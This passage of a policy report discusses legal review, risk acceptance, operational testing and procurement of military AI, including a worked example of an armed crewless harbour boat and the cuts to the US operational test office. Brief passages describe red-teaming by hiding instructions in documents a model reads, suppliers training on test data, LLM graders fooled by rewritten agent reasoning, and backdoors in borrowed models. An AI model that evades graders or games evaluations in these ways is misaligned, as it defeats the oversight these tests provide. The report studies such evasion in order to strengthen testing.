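A weapon also needs a legal review, separate from its safety rating. Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that are party to it to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States, which is not, reviews new weapons under its own policy.

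The reviewer, normally a military or government lawyer, asks whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering by its nature, and whether its users can direct it at a military target. A lawful weapon can still be too dangerous to field. For example, a captain would be right to refuse a naval gun that sometimes fires late, even though it breaks no treaty.

AI makes it harder for a lawyer to judge whether a weapon can be directed at a military target. With a shell, the lawyer can look at how accurately it lands, but with a weapon that chooses its own targets, the answer depends on how well the software tells soldiers from civilians in particular places and weather. The lawyer therefore needs the test results and the operating envelope, and may need to review the weapon again if the supplier retrains the model. The British directive requires teams to take legal advice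 at the start of an AI project and at relevant later stages.

The US Defense Department has put a time limit on some legal reviews. In September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum on defences against drones under which lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Ten days is probably plenty for a jammer much like one that lawyers have already reviewed. Whether it is enough for a new weapon that picks its own targets depends on whether "necessary information" includes test results in realistic conditions. If it does, the limit gives programmes a good reason to test early.

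An official who refuses a request to use one of these systems must give a signed explanation, which goes to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. This is reasonable, since commanders under attack deserve an answer. Requiring an explanation for approvals too would be fairer, because otherwise approving a request is always less work than refusing one.

### Senior review of autonomous weapons

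The US also has a special review for autonomous weapons, set out in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban such weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must judge the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate without a person in the loop for each attack.

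Three senior officials must approve the weapon at each of two points:

| When | Who must approve |
|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |

Having two approvals is sensible. The design is cheap to change before development, when there is little evidence of how the system performs. That evidence exists by the second approval, before fielding, but by then the department has already spent the money. Emil Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, gives one of the approvals before development and also convenes the Barrier Removal Board, so the vice chairman and the policy under secretary are the more independent approvers at that stage.

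Many weapons are exempt from the review, including those that engage only targets an operator has selected. Some defensive weapons that attack equipment under an operator's supervision are also exempt, for example when they protect a crewed ship or an occupied base from an attack that arrives too fast for ordinary control. A programme that claims an exemption must document why it qualifies, before development and again before fielding. A working group drawn from policy, engineering, testing, legal and other offices advises on whether a weapon needs senior approval, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

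The Congressional Research Service reports that the deputy secretary can also waive the senior review for "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a significant loophole and quoted a department spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Nobody may have been building such weapons, or the exemptions may have covered the ones being built. The statement is seven years old, and the department does not appear to publish a list of later reviews.

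A larger gap is that the directive applies only to weapons, which seems to leave out targeting software such as a decision aid that recommends a thousand targets a day for missiles fired by others. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the department should treat the software-driven process of finding and attacking targets as a weapon system in its own right. A good argument against this is that if every map and database that feeds an attack counts as a weapon, three of the department's busiest officials will have to review them all. A narrower rule could cover only software that ranks or nominates targets.

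On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*. The deadline passed on 3 September and no new version seems to be public, so the January 2023 version is the best guide to current rules. The department must notify the defence committees in Congress of any change. Congress may also add its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Senate bill on autonomous weapons and a less detailed House bill that would require the department to update the directive. The article called final passage of the Senate rules uncertain.

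### An armed boat in a harbour

Suppose a navy wants a crewless armed boat to defend a base in a busy harbour against small boats packed with explosives. The hazard is that the crewless boat misidentifies a friendly vessel, such as a police launch, as an attacker and fires on it. People could die, so the severity is catastrophic.

The boat will serve for ten years. In an open harbour, friendly vessels would come within range 10,000 times in that period, and the software mistakes one friendly vessel in 2,000 for an attacker. (All these numbers are invented.) The navy adds three safeguards:

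- **A restricted area.** The port closes the water near the piers, and a lock in the firing circuit stops the boat from shooting outside it. Only 100 friendly vessels stray into the area in ten years.
- **Warnings.** The boat uses lights, a siren and a radio call. Of the 100 strays, 90 turn back or identify themselves.
- **Human approval.** A sailor ashore watches the camera feed and must approve each shot. The navy assumes that the sailor refuses nine out of ten mistaken requests.

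| Safeguards | Expected attacks on friendly vessels in ten years | Probability level | Risk | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | Frequent | High | Service acquisition executive |
| Restricted area | 0.05 | Probable | High | Service acquisition executive |
| Area and warnings | 0.005 | Occasional | High | Service acquisition executive |
| Area, warnings and human approval | 0.0005 | Remote | Serious | Programme executive officer |

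The safeguards make a wrongful attack 10,000 times less likely, yet the decision to accept the risk moves down only one level. That seems right for a weapon that could still kill a police crew. To reach a Medium rating, the navy would have to make an attack at least another 500 times less likely, and it could never gather enough evidence to show that it had.

Changing the weapon would reduce the risk more. If the boat fired a net to jam propellers, and the worst likely outcome was a minor injury, the severity would drop to marginal. The restricted area and warnings would then bring the risk down to Medium, and the programme manager could accept it even if no sailor approved each shot. The navy would also have to consider that the net might stop fewer attackers. MIL-STD-882E similarly recommends that teams first try to eliminate the hazard, then change the design, then add safety devices,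 then warnings, and rely on procedures and training last.

Under British rules, the armed boat would be a special attention case because it uses force. Without safeguards, a team would struggle to justify rating its risk below severe, so the case would go to the second permanent secretary. With all three safeguards in place, the team might argue for a rating of major, and a ministry-wide committee would decide.

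In the US, the boat could probably avoid the senior review for autonomous weapons. If a sailor selects every target, the boat is semi-autonomous and exempt. If the boat also has a mode in which it fires without approval, the navy could claim the exemption for supervised defence of an occupied base. That exemption covers only equipment as targets. A crewless boat full of explosives clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a speedboat with people on board does, and the programme should ask the working group before building the mode. The navy would lose this exemption if it later sent the boat to patrol a strait on its own.

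### Probabilities with no data behind them

Everything in the table depends on an error rate of one in 2,000. Supporting that figure would take thousands of realistic encounters, and a programme may have run only a few dozen. Representative data is the preferred basis under MIL-STD-882E, but teams that have none may use the verbal descriptions instead. An engineer who believes in the design can therefore honestly call an accident "unlikely, but possible", which is enough to rate its probability as Remote.

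The multiplication is also suspect because it assumes the safeguards fail independently, and fog could defeat several at once. The camera might misread the police launch, the launch's crew might not see the warning lights, and the sailor ashore would be looking at the same grey picture as the software. Vessels that ignore the warnings may also be unusual. Some will have lost their radio or steering, and a boat drifting towards a pier without answering looks a lot like an attack. If the software misjudges one in 200 of these vessels, the expected number of wrongful attacks rises tenfold and the risk is High again.

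A service can deal with this by requiring evidence for every number. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for the US Defense Department's needs, organises assurance around explicit claims and the evidence for each, such as test reports and records of where the training data came from. For the boat, one claim would be that nine out of ten strays obey the warnings, and the evidence might be a month of trials with local fishing crews. If the team has only an opinion, the service could make it use the next worse probability level. That would be too harsh on some good designs, but it would give their teams a reason to collect data.

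### Systems split up to fit under a threshold

A team can also lower a rating by splitting one hazard into several. The boat with the restricted area and warnings but no human approval has a High risk, with 0.005 expected attacks. If the team instead lists a separate hazard for each of six types of friendly vessel, and all six types stray equally often, each hazard has an expected value of about 0.0008. That is Remote, so each risk is only Serious. A more junior official can then accept the risks, even though the boat is as dangerous as before.

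Risk also adds up across a fleet. One boat with all three safeguards has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a wrongful attack over its life. Forty such boats have a combined chance of about 1 in 50, which rates as High risk. MIL-STD-882E describes probability levels for both a single item and a fleet, and a service should make teams report both.

A programme can also divide the equipment. The navy might put the cameras on an unarmed boat and the gun on the pier. Directive 3000.09 does not cover unarmed platforms, so on paper the boat appears to be just a sensor, even though its software chooses what the gun shoots at. In Britain, a team could present the same arrangement as two moderate-risk projects and keep both decisions inside its own organisation.

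Teams often split a system for rating without intending to cheat, because engineers build large systems in parts and separate contracts make the split look natural. The technical authority should therefore decide where a system begins and ends, and rate the whole path from sensor to shot. It can spot deliberate splitting fairly easily by looking for ratings just under a threshold. If a third of a programme's hazards are rated barely below High, somebody should ask how the team chose its categories.

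### Human approval that nobody has tested

Human approval is the only safeguard that changes who accepts the boat's risk, so the assumption about how often the sailor refuses mistaken requests deserves the most scrutiny. The risk is Serious if the sailor refuses nine out of ten, but stays High if the sailor refuses eight or fewer. The navy would need to know the actual rate, which it can't learn from a procedure that says a sailor must approve each shot.

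There are good reasons to doubt a figure of nine out of ten. An attacker at 40 knots crosses 500 metres in about 24 seconds. If the restricted area is that wide and the warnings take 15 seconds, the sailor has nine seconds to look at a small vessel on a screen, which the software has already labelled an attacker. The sailor may also have seen mostly correct requests in training. The Patriot operator who approved a shot at a US Navy aircraft in 2003 was in much the same position.

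The navy can measure this cheaply in exercises by showing the sailor recordings of friendly vessels that the software has labelled as attackers, mixed with real attack profiles, and counting how many of the friendly vessels the sailor refuses to approve as targets. The trials should include night watches and bad weather, and should also count the real attackers that the sailor wrongly lets through. Until it has results, the navy should rate the boat as if human approval caught none of the software's errors. If the results are poor, a wider restricted area would help more than another training course. At 1,500 metres, the sailor would have nearly a minute to decide after the warnings.

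Human approval also affects how much engineering work is required. If a sailor completes each command and there are enough independent safeguards, the boat's software could move from category 1 to category 3, where code analysis is not required. An untested assumption about one sailor could therefore allow a less senior person to accept the risk, with less engineering work to support the decision.

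### Ratings that outlive an update

The programme executive officer accepts the risk of using one version of the boat in one harbour. Six months later, the supplier retrains the model to recognise a new type of attack craft. The retrained model catches more attackers, but it mistakes one friendly vessel in 1,000 for an attacker, up from one in 2,000. The expected number of wrongful attacks doubles to 0.001, which returns the risk to High. The officer's acceptance no longer covers the risk, but the boat is still on patrol and its risk is still recorded as Serious.

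British and American rules both require reassessment after certain changes to a system or its use. In Britain, teams must repeat the ethical risk assessment when a material change in scope or outputs affects the overall risk. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* adds that the British directive requires continuing assurance whenever a model is modified. America's Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review if the algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change enough to put the weapon outside its earlier approval. Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum bars services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

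The ban on repeated reviews makes sense for hardware, since the army learns little by re-examining a radar that the navy cleared last month. But with AI, nobody knows whether a change is material until they have tested it. The supplier of the harbour boat would honestly describe the new model as an improvement. In some programmes, nobody may even be checking for the effects of a change. KJZZ reported that three of the ten officials in the GAO survey didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment.

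A service can avoid arguing over each update by writing the triggers into the original acceptance. For the boat, the rating might lapse whenever the supplier retrains the model, the navy moves the boat to another harbour, or the number of strays exceeds 20 in a year. The navy could then run a short standard set of tests on friendly vessels and renew the rating the same day if the error rate hasn't risen. If the error rate has risen to one in 1,000, the decision goes back to the acquisition executive. Until the executive decides, the boat can stay in service with its gun locked, keeping watch and sounding its siren.

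## Setting up a testing authority for AI

The navy had only assumed the error rates behind the armed harbour boat's risk rating, so somebody has to measure them. The supplier will already have done developmental testing, which looks for faults during design and checks the system against its specification. Operational testing then checks whether the system works for its mission by having typical users operate it in realistic conditions. In the United States, contractors take part in developmental testing but only the government conducts operational testing, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). A testing authority runs or oversees operational tests and reports the results.

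### What the authority needs

The authority needs a realistic place to test systems. For the vessel-recognition tool, that means a moving deck, with salt on the lens, night watches and a crew with other work to do. A high score on clean recorded images is a poor substitute for testing there. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, warned that technical measures of a system may not match its performance in operations.

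The authority must test each model on data that its supplier has never seen. A supplier who has the test images can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model will then score well without being any better at sea. Detailed feedback causes a milder version of the same problem. If the authority tells a supplier which 12 images its model got wrong, the next version will probably get those 12 right. The authority should therefore keep some images back for the final test and regularly add new ones from patrols.

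In hostile testing, often called red-teaming, testers act as the enemy. They might disguise a patrol boat as a trawler, or hide an instruction in a document that a language model will read. The authority can use its own specialists or invite many outsiders to attack the model. It should report hostile test results separately from the ordinary failure rate, because an enemy who finds one disguise that works will use it on every boat.

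Testing the software alone can also miss problems with how people use it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* describes a US programme to develop AI for air combat, in which expert test pilots often overrode the AI too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. To find such problems, the authority can run the same scenarios with the crew alone, the tool alone and both together. If the crew spots 80 of 100 threats, the tool spots 90, and together they spot 84, the crew is probably overruling the tool when it is right. Better training or a clearer display may then help more than a better model.

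Like Ms Farrow's office, the authority should report to someone above the programme manager, and the official who accepts the risk should receive the testers' report unedited.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the vessel tool fails a trial when it labels a patrol boat as a fishing boat. If it fails with probability p each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n trials with no failures is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, the authority needs enough clean trials to bring that chance down to 5%. This gives n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), which is roughly 3/p when p is small. The last column of this table assumes that the navy can stage 40 trials a day with real boats:

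| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 2 days |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 8 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 75 days |
| 1 in 2,000 (assumed for the harbour boat) | 5,990 | 150 days |

If the tool fails once, the authority needs 473 trials in total, instead of 299, to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100. The authority has to choose between the two plans before it starts. If it runs 299 trials, sees one failure and then adds another 174, a tool that fails once in 100 gets a second chance, which raises its overall probability of passing from 5% to about 8%.

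Under the shorter plan, the authority would also reject many good tools. A tool that fails once in 1,000 trials, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials and being rejected. If the authority plans for 473 trials and allows one failure, the chance of rejecting that tool falls to about 8%. The extra 174 trials take less than five days, which seems worth it for a tool that crews need.

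The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent. A video of one boat might contain 50 frames, and the tool may get all 50 right or all 50 wrong for the same reason. In that case, 3,000 frames of 60 boats amount to 60 trials. Sixty trials can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 20, but a supplier who counted frames would claim to have ruled out 1 in 1,000.

The trials must also resemble actual use. Suppose the tool fails once in 1,000 trials by day and once in 20 at night. If a tenth of the trials take place at night, the average failure rate is about 1 in 170. On patrols that spend half their time in darkness, it is about 1 in 39. If an enemy attacks only at night, the rate rises to 1 in 20, and more daytime trials would not reveal this. The authority should therefore set a separate target for each important condition and publish the mix of conditions with the result.

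Replaying recorded footage is much cheaper than staging trials with real boats, since a computer can process thousands of recordings overnight. The navy could use recordings to measure how well the model recognises vessels, and keep sea trials for what recordings don't include, mainly the crew and an opponent who reacts.

### When a new version arrives every 30 days

Hegseth's January strategy calls for new commercial models to be in use within 30 days of public release, so testers will often have to work at about that pace. Suppose the supplier of the vessel tool also sends a new version every 30 days. If testers spend all 30 days on each version while ships use the previous one, they complete 1,200 trials, which is enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 400 but not 1 in 1,000.

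The simplest remedy is for the navy to take only every third version. Testers then have 90 days and 3,600 trials, which is enough to test for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Ships would wait longer for improvements, so the navy needs a faster route for a version that fixes a dangerous fault.

Testers can also carry over old evidence when the change could not have affected what they measured:

| What changed | Evidence that carries over | What testers repeat |
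|---|---|---|
| The screen layout, with the same model | Recognition results | Trials with crews |
| The camera, with the same model | Results on how crews use the display | Recognition tests with the new camera |
| The model, after retraining | Old results, if a comparison supports them | The comparison, then trials wherever the versions differ |
| Something the supplier cannot describe | None | Everything |

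When a model is retrained, testers run the old and new versions on the same fresh recordings. The new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two disagree, so its failure rate can't exceed the old failure rate plus the rate of disagreement. Suppose earlier trials showed with 95% confidence that the old version's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the two versions agree on all 2,995 fresh recordings, testers can also be 95% confident that the rate of disagreement is below 1 in 1,000. The new version's failure rate is then below 2 in 1,000, with at least 90% confidence because either 95% result could be wrong. This method saves a lot of work because testers don't have to label recordings on which the versions agree.

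A useful update will give different results from the old version on some recordings. If the two differ on 60 of 10,000 recordings, experts need to examine only those 60. If the new version is right in 50 cases and wrong in ten, it is more accurate overall, but the navy may still prefer the old version if all ten errors involve police launches at night. The method works less well for chatbots, because two answers can differ in wording but mean the same thing, so somebody has to judge which differences matter.

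### The US operational test office

The best-known testing authority is the US Defense Department's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983, after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and a new anti-aircraft gun had failed its tests, according to a letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The director reports directly to the defence secretary and Congress. The law requires the office to approve the operational test plans of every major weapon programme. The Army, Navy and Air Force carry out the tests through their own test organisations, and the office judges whether the testing was adequate.

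The office also wrote *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets the Department of Defense's binding procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The procedures took effect on 9 December 2024. On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. It would also keep 15 military staff and one senior leader, and it had seven days to end all contractor support.

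In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant, non-essential functions that the law did not require. He argued that these functions made it harder to get the best systems to troops quickly. MeriTalk reported that the department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

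Estimates of how much the office shrank vary because some authorised posts were vacant. The order removed 76% of the 126 authorised civilian posts. Twenty of the 126 were vacant, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 94 people in the office, including military staff, which would make the cut about half.

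Hegseth's complaint about delay has some merit. GAO reported in 2025 that 79 major weapon programmes expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first capability. GAO thought delays usually came from unrealistic plans that testing then exposed, though programmes often blame the problems found in testing. It also found that department policies for most weapon spending largely did not provide for involving testers early, testing in short cycles or collecting users' views throughout. GAO recommended involving testers sooner. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

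It is also plausible that the office duplicated work, since each service has its own testers. But Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats who oppose the cuts, wrote in August 2026 that the department had still given Congress no analysis to justify them. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said the cuts were partly a response to the office's plans to oversee testing of the Golden Dome missile defence system. If so, Hegseth cut a testing authority partly because it was about to do its job, but no public document confirms this.

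### What GAO found after the cuts

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) examined the results. The office had 173 programmes on its oversight list in fiscal year 2025, down from 265 a year earlier. Some left for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. The remaining staff said they each had more programmes, or had programmes in fields they didn't know well. A contractor ran the database of test data, so the end of a support contract disrupted access for about two months.

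GAO's findings on fast-track projects matter most for AI. The "middle tier of acquisition" lets a service prototype and field equipment without many of the usual steps. Military Times (2026) reported that Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of these projects, but that by February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110. Staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid testing that the law would otherwise require. The office probably sees even less of the many AI tools that fall outside the law on operational testing.

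GAO did not identify any weapon that reached troops with a fault the office had missed. Its warning rests heavily on interviews with the remaining staff, who have an interest in a larger office. But an accident count after only a year would be a poor test of that warning, because many of the affected systems won't have seen combat yet and a department with fewer testers is less likely to discover problems.

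The office has since recovered a little. GAO's staffing data show 45 authorised civilian posts in January 2026, about a third of the original number:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |

Cyber testing is almost back to its earlier size, but land warfare testing is not. Military Times reported that the reorganisation also removed a directorate covering policy and emerging technologies. The deputy directors used to rank roughly with two-star generals when dealing with the services. The office replaced them with more junior staff who also kept their existing jobs, though the director told GAO that he wanted to make the posts more senior.

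Congress has pushed back through the defence policy law for fiscal year 2026, which requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. In January, lawmakers also added a statement of support for the office to a spending bill. Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Boost Key Pentagon Test Office Slashed by Hegseth* (2026) described the statement as a warning without legal force. The office then missed a deadline to tell Congress how the reorganisation had affected testing.

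By the end of July 2026, the office had also removed its unclassified annual reports from its public website. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that a department official said adversaries could use AI to assemble detailed profiles of US weaknesses from them. The concern is reasonable, because AI makes it much easier to combine scattered facts. But removing every report, including ones that had been public for years, does little about the copies adversaries already have. It mainly makes the reports harder to find for taxpayers and allies who buy the same weapons.

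The law protected the office's existence and formal duties, but it did not stop the secretary from removing most of the people who carried them out. A country that sets up a testing authority for AI should therefore consider protecting its staffing and budget, perhaps by requiring the minister to explain to the legislature any large cut before it takes effect. The authority should also own its test data. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the department needs its own repository. Such a repository would have prevented the two-month disruption.

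### The former directors' proposal

Douglas Schmidt and Nickolas Guertin, the office's last two directors before the cuts, agree that testing has to change. In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (2025), they propose reinvesting in a modernised organisation that combines experienced testers with automation, AI and simulation. It would also use digital twins, which are detailed computer models of real equipment. These could show, before an expensive field trial, that a particular drone can't connect to a particular network under enemy jamming.

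Carmakers already use simulation to test vehicles, but Schmidt and Guertin point out that a car has to work with far fewer other systems than a weapon in a joint operation. Few defence projects have shown that simulation can replace operational testing in a changing battle. If the department removes its testers before simulation has proved reliable, it could end up with neither experienced testers nor reliable tools.

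Like Kane and Chaudhry, they argue that users distrust poorly tested systems, and they too give no usage figures. They also ran the office, which gives them a reason to think well of it. Their proposal still fits the time available. A monthly update cycle leaves too little time for thousands of live trials, so a testing authority needs automation to keep up and people to check whether the automated tests resemble the real mission.

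### Automated testing tools and current guidance

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US armed forces, asked companies for an "evaluation harness", shared software for running many AI models through the same tests. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness' to standardize testing* (2026) reported that the project, MYSTIC DEPOT, was a partnership with the office that oversees US intelligence agencies.

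The specification covers much of what a testing authority needs. The system must work on classified networks, launch automated attacks on a model and simulate a failing communications link. Its tests must be hard for suppliers to game. Peck, a correspondent for Defense News, reported that it must also compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, and must not favour any supplier's design. Proposals were due by 24 March. No contract award or test result seems to be public, so for now MYSTIC DEPOT mainly shows what the department thinks it lacks.

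Britain is further along with its AI Model Arena, which was due to assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) reports that it went live in March 2026. The UK Ministry of Defence presents it in *Launching the AI Model Arena* as a way to sort suppliers before fuller testing, and predicts that automated evaluation will eventually give as much insight as more intensive reviews in much less time. The ministry has not published results to support this prediction.

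A Model Arena competition that opened in September shows how the process works. UK Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability* (2026) invited suppliers to compete on detecting military objects for a swarm of autonomous drones:

1. From 16 September to 11 October, suppliers ran their models against the ministry's task.
2. From 14 to 30 October, those who progressed were to work with military users and more representative data.
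3. In early 2027, the selected suppliers will develop their models further.

It is better to judge suppliers by what their models do than by written proposals, and feedback from soldiers should improve the models. But when many models compete, some will do well by luck. Suppose 100 suppliers each enter a model that fails on average once in 100 trials. About five of the models would pass 299 trials without failing, and a buyer might think those five were much better than the rest. The ministry should test the winners again on data that no supplier has seen, especially after suppliers have had feedback on earlier rounds.

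US testers have more written guidance than they did two years ago. The Department of Defense published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and followed it in September with a guidebook on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025). According to CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, manuals set out what testers must do and guidebooks explain how.

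Guidebooks are generally optional. The manual on AI is binding, but it is a department rule, so the Barrier Removal Board could probably waive parts of it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' memo, the department also lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method), particularly for open-ended uses.

### Systems that plan and use tools

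All of this is harder with agentic AI, systems that pursue a goal over many steps, choose which tools and data to use, and may pass work to other AI agents. In June 2026 the US Defense Department launched Agent Network, which will use such agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. The department promised rigorous testing.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined what that promise would require. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions behind ordinary testing, and concluded that agentic systems weaken all of them:

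| What ordinary testing assumes | Why an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into types and sample each | Two orders to move a unit look alike, but one leaves the main attack unprotected |
| Testers know the inputs in advance | The agent decides which sensors and databases to consult |
| The connected systems stay the same | The agent may gain new tools and helper agents after approval |
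| Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory can carry over between runs |
| Evidence stays valid until somebody changes the system | The agent's memory changes as people use it |
| The goal stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Parts that work alone also work together | Separate agents can produce sound plans that assume different timetables |
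| A person can supervise | The agent may produce more decisions than an officer can check |

When an AI agent works through many steps, each trial needs to cover the whole task. Suppose an agent takes 30 steps to plan a search for a missing ship, and has a 1% chance of an error at each step. If the errors were independent, 26% of its plans would contain at least one. Testing 299 single steps would be poor evidence of how reliable the finished plans are, so the authority needs to test 299 complete plans. If each test takes two hours and ten can run at once, this takes two and a half days. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 25 days, which is most of the time before the next monthly version.

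An agent's memory also makes it harder to test. Testers have to reset the memory before each trial to keep the trials independent, but an agent at sea may have accumulated months of it. Richard and colleagues give the example of an agent that maintains a picture of nearby ships from one watch to the next. An incoming officer inherits the agent's guesses mixed with real observations and can't tell them apart. Because the software hasn't changed, nothing prompts a new test. Testers could save copies of the memory after a day, a month and six months in service, and run a full set of trials from each.

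Testers need to examine the steps an agent takes as well as its final answer, because it can do something dangerous and still reach a good plan. Reading thousands of records of these steps takes a lot of staff time, so developers often use another language model to grade them. Richard and colleagues cite research in which rewriting an agent's recorded reasoning, without changing its actions, raised the grader's false-positive rate by up to 90%. They recommend using such graders to decide which records people should read, but not to certify a system.

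Tests of individual agents can miss dangers that arise when the agents work together. In one experiment, an attacker who combined two apparently safe models got unsafe output 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% when attacking either model alone. The experiment did not involve a military system, but it is a good reason for testers to attack the whole system as well as each agent.

Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrow claims about agents. The navy might claim only that the search agent recommends search areas in one region, using five named sources of data. A separate program would block any order to an aircraft unless an officer had approved the order. Testers would run the same search many times to measure how much the agent's plans vary. They would also keep a frozen copy of the approved agent, with its original memory, and periodically give the copy the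 same information that the agent at sea receives. If the two began to recommend different areas, testers would investigate.

Richard and colleagues did not test any agents in their study, and mostly inferred the problems from how agents work. They used public documents, so they may have missed classified programmes that have already solved some of these problems. Several of the methods they recommend come from other industries and have not been tried in military command. But the department has already launched Agent Network, so a testing authority may have to use imperfect methods now.

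Where testers can't get the evidence, the study recommends setting conditions under which an approval expires and naming someone to take responsibility for the remaining uncertainty. Approval of the search agent might last 60 days, or end earlier if the agent gained a new data source or differed from its frozen copy on more than one recommendation in 50. The navy would have to choose those limits by judgement at first, and could adjust them once it had seen how much the agent's plans normally vary.

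## Writing safety into procurement

Ms Farrow can test version 7 of the vessel tool only if the supplier gives it to her in time, and she won't know to look for new faults unless someone tells her that the model has changed. The supplier doesn't have to do either for the navy unless the contract requires it. A service can order its own engineers and captains to follow safety rules, but its power over a private company comes almost entirely from the contract.

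The buyer's bargaining power is greatest just before signing. If three companies want the contract, each will probably agree to share its test results rather than lose to a rival. Two years later, with the tool on 60 ships and the crews used to it, the supplier can refuse the same request or charge heavily for it. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, calls the contracting stage a critical opportunity because it settles what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is accountable for certain failures.

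A service has less power over the largest AI companies. The US Defense Department's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years, and Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a value of almost $2 trillion. A small ministry that buys a few hundred licences can demand even less, and might do better to buy jointly with allies. A buyer that can't get every clause it wants should insist on test access, notice of changes and a workable exit, so that it can at least find a fault and leave.

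### Requirement and choice of supplier

A good requirement specifies a number, the conditions and the harm to avoid. The vessel tool might have to label at least 99 of every 100 patrol boats correctly within two kilometres, day and night, and show "unknown" when the picture is too poor to judge. (The figures in these sample clauses are invented.) If the navy asked only for "high accuracy", a supplier could meet the contract with a tool that works only in daylight, and the navy would have no grounds for complaint.

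Goussac and Boulanin want services to write requirements that are "explicit, testable and contractable" before they invite bids. They also want governments to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and test methods. Companies could then design for those expectations from the start, which should cost less than fixing a finished product.

Some agencies buy AI without a specific requirement. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four US agencies, including four by the Defense Department, and found that in some instances industry had introduced AI to agencies that had not asked for it. The navy should write the requirement before it buys, even when a supplier has spotted a use it missed. Otherwise it will judge the product by the supplier's demonstration.

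The invitation to bid should include all the safety terms, so that a company that won't accept them drops out before anyone depends on it. Each bidder should also supply an AI bill of materials, which lists the models, data sets and training settings behind its product. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) explains that a borrowed model can carry a hidden backdoor or corrupted data into the finished system. The list may also show that two bidders built on the same model. Buying one product as a backup for the other would then protect the organisation if a supplier went bankrupt, but not if the shared model had a fault.

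### Test access and rights to data

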